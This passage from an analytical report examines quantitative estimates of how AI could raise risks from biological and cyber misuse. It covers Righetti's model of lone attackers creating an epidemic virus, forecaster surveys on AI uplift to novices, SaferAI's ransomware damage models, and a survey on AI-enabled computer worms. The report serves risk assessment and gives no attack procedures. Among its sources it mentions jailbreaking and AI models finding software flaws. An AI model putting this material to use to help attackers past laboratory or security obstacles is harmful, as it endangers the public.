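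In Righetti's estimates, a "lone attacker" can be up to five people, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs them, and an epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so his figures cover only part of the biological risk from AI.

### Six inputs

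The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

**people × share able to make the virus × share who get past practical obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic**

Righetti does this for three groups and adds the results. Where the table has an arrow, the second figure applies once the AI system is available.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others | Basis |
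|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Measured (in the US) |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Judged |
| Get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% | Inferred from analogy |
| Try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Judged |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Judged |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Inferred from analogy |

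(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as people who would be "caught or stopped", but his detailed tables show that these are the people who would get through.)

Only the number of people comes close to a measurement. US surveys record about 2,600 new PhDs a year in the relevant kinds of biology. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to count 16 years of graduates, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to go from the United States to the world. That gives nearly 90,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after looking at private estimates.

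Righetti found no public laboratory study of what share of people could make the virus. One expert panel had put a novice's chance of success at 0 to 5 per cent and a highly skilled person's at 55 to 75 per cent. Answers to a forecasting survey implied about 1 per cent for graduates and 11 per cent for PhDs. As a further check, he used error rates from other technical work. If making influenza takes 14 difficult steps and an expert fails at each about 3 per cent of the time, as often as surgeons make mistakes, the expert succeeds 65 per cent of the time (0.97^14). Similar comparisons gave graduates about a 0.02 per cent chance, a fiftieth of the figure he chose for them.

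These percentages also depend on how soon people give up. Righetti assumes that about half of attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required. He bases this mainly on terrorist plots and forecasts, and checks it against data on dieting, gym membership and New Year's resolutions. The survey answers imply that most of the graduates who would succeed today are those prepared to try for a year or more. Because most would-be attackers would quit within a few months, an AI system would have to make novices much faster to make a large difference.

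The practical obstacles include obtaining materials and avoiding police attention. Righetti collects success rates from past crimes. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, 10 succeeded. Thieves got away with 18 of 23 elaborate heists, and two of 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target. He then raises his estimate, because people who have already done the laboratory work are probably unusually capable.

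Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack. Righetti counts roughly two past cases in which a science graduate might have chosen a contagious agent if one had been available, or about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. The same rate for plots against US presidents is about 0.1. Public records may miss most attempts. Known ricin cases in the United States average about one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was above ten a year.

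Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three judgements: 40 per cent that any known virus design could cause one, 50 per cent that the attacker picks such a design, and 80 per cent that it then spreads. The result is 16 per cent, which he rounds to 20. He relied heavily on private conversations for this estimate and withheld the details for security reasons. He bases the death toll on centuries of records of natural epidemics, but even these averages depend heavily on rare disasters. Most of those he compared lie between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he ignores epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

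### Why the table does not multiply out

A reader who multiplies the figures in the table will not get Righetti's results.

| | Table multiplied out | Righetti's result (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People who could do it, baseline | 152,000 | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) |
| People who could do it, with AI | 1.4 million | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | 0.17% | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) |
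| Chance of an epidemic per year, with AI | 1.4% | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 4,300 | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 34,000 | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti gave each input a range, had a computer draw 100,000 sets of values from those ranges, and reported the median result. The ranges have long upper tails, which pull a mean well above the median. The 2.5 million deaths in the table is a mean. Its 90 per cent range runs from 0.1 to 10 million, and a lognormal distribution (a common choice for such lopsided quantities) with that range has a median of only 1 million:

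√(0.1 million × 10 million) = 1 million

Multiplying 1 million by 0.15 per cent gives 1,500 deaths, much closer to the published 2,000. Some of the remaining gap comes from inconsistent inputs. Righetti's detailed tables give 26 per cent instead of 33 for getting past the obstacles, and 0.05 per cent instead of 0.1 for the laboratory success of people without a science degree. With these values, about 98,000 people are capable at baseline.

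The distinction matters because "expected deaths" normally means the mean. If the results are also roughly lognormal, their ranges imply means about four times the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and more than 50,000 with AI. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, and using the means would bring that closer to $400 billion. But most of the difference comes from the upper tails, the least certain part of the model.

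### Where the increase comes from

A laboratory trial could measure one of the changes Righetti makes for the AI scenario, the rise in graduates' success rate from 1 to 11 per cent. He bases the others on judgement. A system that helps graduates this much would presumably help PhDs and people without degrees too, and more people might try if they thought they would succeed. Adding the changes one at a time, using the table's figures, shows how much each contributes.

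| Changes included | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| More graduates can make the virus | 0.57% |
| So can more PhDs and others | 0.81% |
| Graduates and others are twice as willing to try | 1.4% |

Only a third of the increase comes from the change the trial would measure. Help with planning has no separate effect because Righetti leaves the third input unchanged. He assumes that better plans would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people AI newly enables.

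PhDs, though far outnumbered, account for about 70 per cent of the risk at baseline but less than a fifth with AI. Doubling only their laboratory success would raise the baseline risk by about 70 per cent, so the lack of laboratory trials with trained biologists matters a great deal to this estimate.

Righetti imagined a trial that would give 100 graduates three months to produce a live virus. Active Site ran a shorter trial with easier tasks, yet the upper end of a rough 95 per cent interval for the gain from AI was only about 7 percentage points. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the 10-point threshold.

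Willingness to try has a much larger effect on the total. For PhDs and graduates, Righetti's range runs from about a tenth of his central estimate to about ten times it. If people in every group were ten times as willing, the risk without AI would be 1.5 per cent a year, higher than his estimate with AI. If they were a tenth as willing, the risk with AI would be 0.1 per cent a year, lower than his estimate without it.

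In both cases, AI would still multiply the risk by about seven, because the same error affects both scenarios. The relative increase is therefore more reliable than either total, even though the ranges for the two scenarios overlap widely. However, setting a risk threshold requires an estimate of the total.

The inputs also reinforce one another. In Righetti's simulations, raising graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves the toll below 10,000 deaths a year if nothing else changes. Raising only their willingness, to one in a million, leaves it below 33,000. Raising both pushes it above 100,000. A scenario in which AI helps attackers find a more dangerous virus gives 52,000 deaths a year, mainly because he raises the number of deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

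Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting, reviewed a draft and gave their own figures. Their medians were close to Righetti's, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This only mildly supports his estimates, because the reviewers could see them when giving their own. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. It is also odd that the specialists' median chance of an epidemic tripled while their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

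### A curve made of forecasts

Forecasters can also skip the intermediate steps and estimate the risk directly from a trial result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to do this. They were to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, in which 5 per cent of the internet-only group finished the core tasks. They then estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Parry and colleagues report these medians:

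| Novices with AI who finish the core tasks | Chance of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This is the nearest thing to a published dose-response curve for AI and biological harm. The three medians lie almost on a straight line. Each extra percentage point of novice success adds 0.020 points of annual risk between the first and second medians, and 0.024 between the second and third. There is no sign of a threshold below which better novice results would not matter, although we can infer little from three medians about what any one forecaster believed.

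The same people had forecast the real trial. Their median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish; the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. The superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent. The ranking of the forecasters is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but nearly everyone expected AI to help more than it did.

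Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the result. Asked about the risk of an outbreak, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That change is small given that they had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold, but it may have been reasonable, because many things besides novices' skill affect the risk, including accidents in professional laboratories.

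However, the answers are hard to reconcile with the curve. Before the result, the typical forecaster expected about 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, which corresponds to a risk of over 0.7 per cent on the curve, but the median risk estimate was 0.3 per cent. Medians from separate questions need not agree, and the forecasters had expected the internet group to do better than the hypothetical trials assumed. Still, the mismatch suggests that people may respond more strongly to a result they are told to imagine than to one they already expect.

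### A benchmark reached early

In an earlier study from the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One survey question was based on a test of AI models, the Virology Capabilities Test, instead of a trial. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, which 57 virologists helped to write, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the test.

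Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. If participants had firmly believed the 1.5 per cent figure, their estimates of the risk should then have risen about fivefold. But when the institute later surveyed the 77 forecasters, their median estimate was still 0.3 per cent.

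The two surveys used different people and slightly different definitions, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. Perhaps people who imagined an AI system with top marks in virology pictured one that was much more capable in other ways too. Still, when AI systems gained the ability, the estimated risk did not rise to match. If an agency had set a limit from the 2025 answers, o3 would have been well over it, but the next group's forecasts would have given the agency little reason to keep that limit.

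The forecasters' two known errors are also in opposite directions. They expected AI to reach the benchmark more than five years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A single correction for expecting too much or too little of AI would therefore make one of the errors worse.

The 2025 study also gives different risk estimates for the same level of ability, depending on the defences in place. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with measures against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

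### Comparing the slopes

All three exercises contain an estimate of how much the annual risk rises as more novices become able to do the laboratory work.

| Exercise | Change in ability | Annual risk | Points of risk per extra point of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model | 10 points more graduates can make influenza, with help in planning | 0.15% → 1.0% | 0.09 |
| Williams and colleagues | AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% → 1.25% | 0.02 |
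| Parry and colleagues | Novices finishing the core tasks rise from 5% to 50% | 0.3% → 1.3% | 0.02 |

Righetti's slope is about four times as steep as the others. Part of the gap arises because his scenario changes more than graduates' laboratory success. If only that changed, the slope would be about 0.04. He also counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. But he excludes accidents and organised groups, which the surveys include, so one might have expected a lower slope.

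The agreement between the two surveys counts for less because they came from the same institute and Bridget Williams worked on both. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 study and used its answers to help choose his own inputs. By contrast, the two slopes for radiation and cancer came from separate groups of people whose deaths researchers had counted.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers doubt that the evidence justified so much attention to biological risk from AI. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public research on two ways AI might help an attacker in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. A chatbot could supply information and plans, or a specialised biological model, such as one that predicts protein shapes, could help design something harmful.

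Peppin and colleagues found four studies of planning with chatbots. One, with a handful of students, reported that chatbots could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's test of GPT-4 found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail to judge it. None of the four studies connected better information to success at any later stage. Peppin and colleagues also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to carry out an attack.

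They argued that biological models often fail outside simulations and that the data needed to improve them are scarce and expensive. An attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. They knew of no case of anyone using such a model to cause harm. They concluded that chatbots and biological models did not pose an immediate risk, and called for research on the whole chain of an attack, from idea to release.

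One reply is that small studies with no significant result do not rule out an effect. Even Active Site's larger trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. The evidence on written work has also changed since 2024, because Zhang and colleagues found a large and statistically clear advantage for novices using AI on biology problems. The sceptics' summary of the planning studies therefore no longer applies to all work done at a computer.

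Righetti's model is another reply to Peppin and colleagues, since it attempts the whole-chain analysis they asked for. It shows that an attack can be very unlikely to succeed and still matter, because an epidemic could kill millions. The 30,000 people Peppin and colleagues cite also fall within his range of 23,000 to 405,000. He makes his assumptions explicit, but most of the later steps in his chain rest on judgement. Peppin and colleagues had objected that nobody had studied those steps, and his model doesn't supply the missing evidence.

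The trial has since supported the sceptics' most important point, that good answers on a screen need not translate into laboratory success. The sceptics also cautioned that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible". Their argument is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger, but it does not give an upper limit on the risk, which a regulator would need in order to conclude that a system was safe enough.

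The disagreement over biological models continues. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Peppin and colleagues' step-by-step approach to assess whether EU rules should cover ESM3, a family of protein-design models. The institute's two curves would be of little help with that question, because both concern novices using chatbots.

### How far to trust an elicited curve

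The argument against using such curves to set limits is that they record what people think about a relationship, and there are hardly any outcomes to check them against. The chance of ten years without an outbreak is 97 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and 88 per cent if it is 1.3 per cent. We would therefore learn very little from a decade without an outbreak about which risk we had faced, and AI systems would have changed many times in the meantime.

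Accuracy on questions that can be checked doesn't show that a forecaster is right about those that can't. The 15 people who forecast the trial best put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for the whole group, and the middle half of their estimates still ran from 0.01 to about 0.7 per cent. Someone can be good at predicting how students will cope with cell culture without knowing any better than others how many people want to start an epidemic. That number may also change as attackers learn what has become possible.

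Opinions varied considerably less in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues see as growing consensus. But participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of the convergence may come from people moving towards the group's view. A regulator who took the narrower range to mean less uncertainty could be too confident in the curve.

There is still a good case for making these estimates. A developer that decides to release an AI model has already made some judgement about the risk, even if it is unwritten. Anyone can challenge Righetti's judgements by changing the inputs in an online version of his model and seeing how the total changes. Someone who agrees with him about the laboratory work but thinks almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic could arrive at a much lower total.

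The model also shows which research would be most useful. Trials can improve the estimates of laboratory success, especially for people with training. Tests of how well DNA suppliers screen orders could replace some of the analogies with heists and assassination plots. Security agencies may have better records of how many people have tried. The chance that a particular virus would cause an epidemic is harder to estimate, because the experiments needed to determine it could be dangerous.

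Better trials would not settle whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. Righetti acknowledges in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by GovAI, that nobody yet knows.

The forecasters made one prediction that someone could check soon. After learning the 2025 result, they expected 7 per cent of the AI group to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. On their curve, that would raise the risk of an outbreak by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If a new trial found 25 per cent, they would have to decide whether the risk had more than doubled or the curve was wrong.

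## Cyberattacks: from benchmark scores to expected damage

Cyber risk should be the easiest kind of AI risk to check against real events, because criminals attack computers every day. Every year, police, insurers and security companies count ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Forecasts of epidemics, by contrast, may go untested for decades. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine models that turn an AI system's benchmark scores into an expected yearly loss in dollars. The models cover attacks by people who use AI as a tool and leave out intrusions by AI agents acting without instruction.

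### Six steps from a score to a loss

Murray and colleagues set out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to cyberattacks. The modellers first chose their scenarios by combining types of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-resourced state agencies, with types of target and attack. They discarded combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical to others, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine remaining scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and an average across them would probably exaggerate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

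Second, they split each scenario into attackers, attempts, damage and chance of success, and divided the chance of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims. Third, they estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from data that predate criminals' widespread use of it, and an expert reviewed each scenario's model. Fourth, they examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as possible indicators of AI ability and kept two. Fifth, they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. Finally, they used a computer to combine the answers into a distribution of yearly losses.

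### Ransomware against small firms

One of the nine scenarios concerns criminal groups of about ten people who hold small firms to ransom. The firms have 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in yearly revenue. Without AI, the modellers estimate the loss as:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The number of groups is also based on a series of estimates. From reports on the largest ransomware brands, the modellers assumed that about 700 partner gangs work with them. They assumed that 200 of these were the right size, and that 40 per cent of the 200 prefer small firms. Of those, they assumed that 40 per cent steal data as well as locking it, and that 29 per cent of the groups that do both break in by the route the scenario covers. That leaves about ten groups. Stricter assumptions gave 1, and looser ones gave 40.

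They compared three figures for the number of attempts per year. A group's working hours would allow about 150, past results suggested 350, and a group would need about 400 to keep its members paid and motivated. They settled on 200. They got the figure of 350 by assuming three or four successful attacks per person per year, but some of the records behind it count successes per "affiliate", which may be one criminal or a whole group. If a group of ten made three or four successful attacks a year in total, the same calculation would give about 35 attempts.

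The modellers calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each of nine stages. They used survey data suggesting that recovery costs a firm about $650,000. They also assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the average loss.

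As a check, the modellers scaled up their groups' ransom income to the roughly 3,000 people they assumed to be in the ransomware trade. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in worldwide ransom payments that the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis reported for 2024. This suggests that the baseline is about the right size overall. The individual factors could still be wrong, since overestimating the number of groups would offset underestimating the number of attempts.

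### How a score becomes a probability

One of the two benchmarks, Cybench, has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. The other, BountyBench, uses a similar number of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work through the small-firm scenario. For each factor, they gave estimates for five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task the system could solve on one benchmark.

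Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, with a range and a degree of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

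Nine scenarios would have required thousands of such estimates, so SaferAI also instructed an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. In the small-firm scenario, which human experts also estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios have only the AI's estimates.

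To combine the answers, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because each round uses a single expert, a pessimist's high figures are multiplied by each other, and the results show the full gap between pessimists and optimists.

The table shows the small-firm scenario with no AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks chosen from both benchmarks. The AI-assisted figures come from the AI stand-ins because *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives their estimates in full.

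| Most likely value | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly damage, multiplied out | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
| Yearly damage, simulated | not given | $103 million | $196 million |
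| Simulated 90% range | not given | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

(The chances of success with AI are the products of the most likely values for the nine stages.)

The simulated $103 million for the AI of late 2025 is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, but the two are different kinds of estimate. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the simulated figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, which can lie far below such a product. The row that multiplies out every column gives a fairer comparison, with damage rising about two and a half times and then nearly sixfold. Most of the first increase comes from the higher chance of success. This comparison is still crude because, as the modellers point out, combining most likely values is statistically unsound.

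The ranges are more informative than the totals. With the AI of late 2025, the yearly loss could be anywhere from $9 million to almost 200 times that, and most of this range overlaps with the range for the more capable AI.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The explanation from the AI stand-ins was that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. When a quantity is skewed toward high values, a narrower range lowers its average even if its most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

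### Two benchmarks carry the mapping

SaferAI's researchers say the main limitation of their approach is probably its reliance on two benchmarks. The nine models estimate every effect of AI from a score on Cybench or BountyBench, including effects that neither benchmark was designed to measure. For example, the modellers tied the size of a ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, though they conceded that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Of the nine scenarios, email fraud showed the largest increase from the AI of late 2025, even though neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The AI stand-ins attributed this increase to AI's ability to write convincing personal messages, so they must have relied on information other than the scores.

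Placing a real AI system on the scale is also awkward. The best recorded system had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The modellers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. In fact it had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. In toxicological terms, the dose was wrong before anyone estimated the response, because "an AI that can solve tasks 1 to 14" describes a system that did not exist.

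Also, once an AI system can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, the curve cannot distinguish it from a far more capable successor.

The models also hold defences constant. In reality, criminals would probably attack more often if attacks became more profitable, and firms would spend more on protection if losses rose. Anterola and colleagues likewise assume in their model of cyber harm that AI gives defenders no benefit. They argue that defenders' AI is most mature against routine attacks, and that their result would need rethinking only if defenders' AI also weakened elite intrusions. They acknowledge that this view of defenders' AI is based on their own judgement rather than measurement.

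### Why not ask for the total?

All this work might be unnecessary, because SaferAI could instead show experts a new AI model, along with everything known about it, and ask how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could account for criminals' profits, defenders' reactions and government intervention, which the chain of factors leaves out. If experts agree about every factor but not about the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the factors, and the published range will not reflect that disagreement.

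SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. A chain also shows which factors drive the risk, and therefore where defenders should concentrate. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites studies in which breaking a forecast into parts made it more accurate, but also research in which simple models matched or beat complicated ones, especially where data were sparse. SaferAI has not yet compared a chain with a direct question. Halstead and Righetti used both in a survey for GovAI, so their results give some idea of how a direct question performs.

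### A worm that does $10 billion of damage

In 2017, two worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers), WannaCry and NotPetya, damaged data around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both relied on tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment because a rare ability suddenly became available and the two attacks followed within two months. They conclude that the main obstacle to such worms is developing "elite exploits", and that AI could remove that obstacle.

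The leak supports Halstead and Righetti's view that a lack of ability had limited attacks. It is weaker evidence about what individual hackers would do. Anyone could have used the leaked tools, yet the major attacks of recent years have come from states. For evidence about individuals, Halstead and Righetti point to 1998 to 2005, when security was poorer and individuals regularly released worms.

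Respondents were asked to suppose that anyone could download an AI model with no safeguards, and that it had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop elite exploits. They roughly estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, so thousands of people would gain this ability.

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
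|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2026 of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, without further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI provides the ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage in 2026 from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI provides the ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

(The first row is worked back from reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times.)

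The probability roughly tripled in both groups, but the sample was very small. Of 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first round. Only four experts answered the second. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. The gap between the groups is also about as large as the effect of AI. Superforecasters who assumed AI had provided the ability gave a probability only slightly higher than the experts gave without that assumption.

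Halstead and Righetti also built a simple model that combines their own range for the damage with separate estimates of how capable and how willing different attackers are. In that model, AI with this ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The 90 per cent intervals span one to two orders of magnitude. Respondents disagreed especially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level criminals are.

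The direct questions had mixed results. Between 2009 and 2025, two worms each did at least $1 billion of damage. Together they did $11 billion, an average of less than $1 billion a year. Respondents who estimated total damage directly gave baselines of $15 billion and $10 billion, which Halstead and Righetti call implausible. But when the same people estimated the chance of a $10 billion worm, their answers implied about $2.4 billion and $1 billion a year, much closer to the record. So experts may be able to judge a specific event reasonably well without a chain of factors, but asking them for an expected total that depends mostly on rare disasters seems to work badly.

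As in Righetti's estimates for biological attacks, the ratios varied less than the totals. All four increases in the table are between 3-fold and 4.5-fold, even though the baselines for damage look about ten times too high.

The median expert expected AI to provide this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both answers came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti have not examined that model closely, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would already provide this ability. No such version was public when they wrote, and the 41 per cent forecast was for a world in which anyone could use the model, so a year without a $10 billion worm would be almost no evidence about whether the forecast was right.

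### What cybercrime costs already

To detect an increase in harm, researchers need to know how much harm there was before. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates and finds that published figures range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some of the headline numbers come from security companies, which have a commercial reason to make the problem look large.

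GovAI built its own estimate from three sources. A US academic survey of individuals, scaled up to the world, gives losses of about $200 billion a year. A British government survey of businesses, also scaled up, gives another $200 billion for losses and the cost of responding to attacks. Spending on protection adds about $100 billion. The total is around $500 billion, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are even harder to value.

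Some developers treat $100 billion of damage as a level that calls for extra safeguards. On GovAI's central estimate of baseline cybercrime damage, AI would reach that level by increasing cybercrime by 20 per cent, and making existing crimes more efficient might be enough to do this. The increase needed would be 100 per cent if the true baseline is at the bottom of GovAI's interval and 10 per cent if it is at the top. A company that promises to act at $100 billion therefore cannot say how large an increase in cybercrime would reach its threshold.

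GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous to directly reveal gradual increases due to AI. Another problem is that the total includes spending on protection, so it would rise if firms bought more security software out of fear of AI, even if criminals did nothing new.

SaferAI's small-firm scenario amounts to about 0.02 per cent of GovAI's central estimate. Even a sixfold increase would be too small to detect in the worldwide total, so testing SaferAI's model would require figures for the same kind of attack on the same kind of firm.

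### Mythos Preview as a natural experiment

Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in ability, which should be easier to detect in the figures than steady progress. In tests before its release, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had survived for 27 years. According to Halstead and Righetti, earlier AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at developing ways to exploit them, and models improved dramatically at developing exploits in 2026. If harm closely followed the ability of the best model, losses should have started to rise soon after April.

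However, most attackers had no access to the model, because Anthropic initially gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The 2017 leak had given everyone a new ability, whereas this release gave one mainly to defenders. In toxicological terms, the substance became more potent but exposure to it hardly changed. If losses stayed flat afterwards, that could be because the ability does little harm or because few criminals had it.

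Defenders also used such tools before Mythos Preview. An earlier Anthropic model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks of work with Mozilla, its maker. Fourteen were serious, equal to about a fifth of all the serious Firefox flaws fixed in the previous year. Each flaw defenders fix leaves one fewer for attackers to exploit, so a more capable model could reduce losses.

Halstead and Righetti think attackers would gain more than defenders in the first weeks and months after a capable model becomes widely available, because AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but does much less to make people install the fixes. They estimate that 90 per cent of users of widely used software install a fix within two weeks to three months, although they lack good recent data. After six to twelve months, they think defenders might benefit more, as developers use AI to check new software before releasing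 it. Losses could rise and then fall within about a year, and an annual total might not show either change.

Early access is meant to give defenders time before attackers catch up. In both groups of the worm survey, the median respondent thought a four-month head start would reduce the risk compared with immediate release to everyone. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and some thought releasing the model to everyone afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

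These effects make counts of software flaws a particularly poor measure of harm. A US government database already records more than 30,000 new flaws a year. If defenders used AI to find and report thousands more, the count would rise even as software became safer. The number of flaws that criminals have exploited would be a better measure, but investigators can count only those they discover.

Ransomware losses are closer to the harm, but they fluctuated widely well before Mythos Preview. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* collects figures from the security company Sophos's annual surveys of firms. The average cost of recovering from an attack was $1.82 million in the 2023 survey, about $2.8 million in 2024 and $1.53 million in 2025. The average ransom among firms that paid rose 2.6-fold between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and payments then halved by another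 Sophos measure. For the small-firm scenario, the simple multiplication gave an increase of about two and a half times from the AI of late 2025. Ransoms have changed by that much in a year, apparently for other reasons.

Such surveys are also slow. Sophos ran its 2024 survey in January and February and asked firms about the previous year. On the same timetable, firms would not report on the months after Mythos Preview until early 2027.

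Many victims never report an attack, and some do not notice one. In a British government survey published in 2025, 43 per cent of businesses said they had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year, a decrease that the government attributed to fewer small firms identifying fraudulent emails. Those firms may have received fewer such emails, or criminals may have sent more convincing ones that went unnoticed. AI would help criminals write convincing emails, so its successful use could appear in the survey as a fall in crime.

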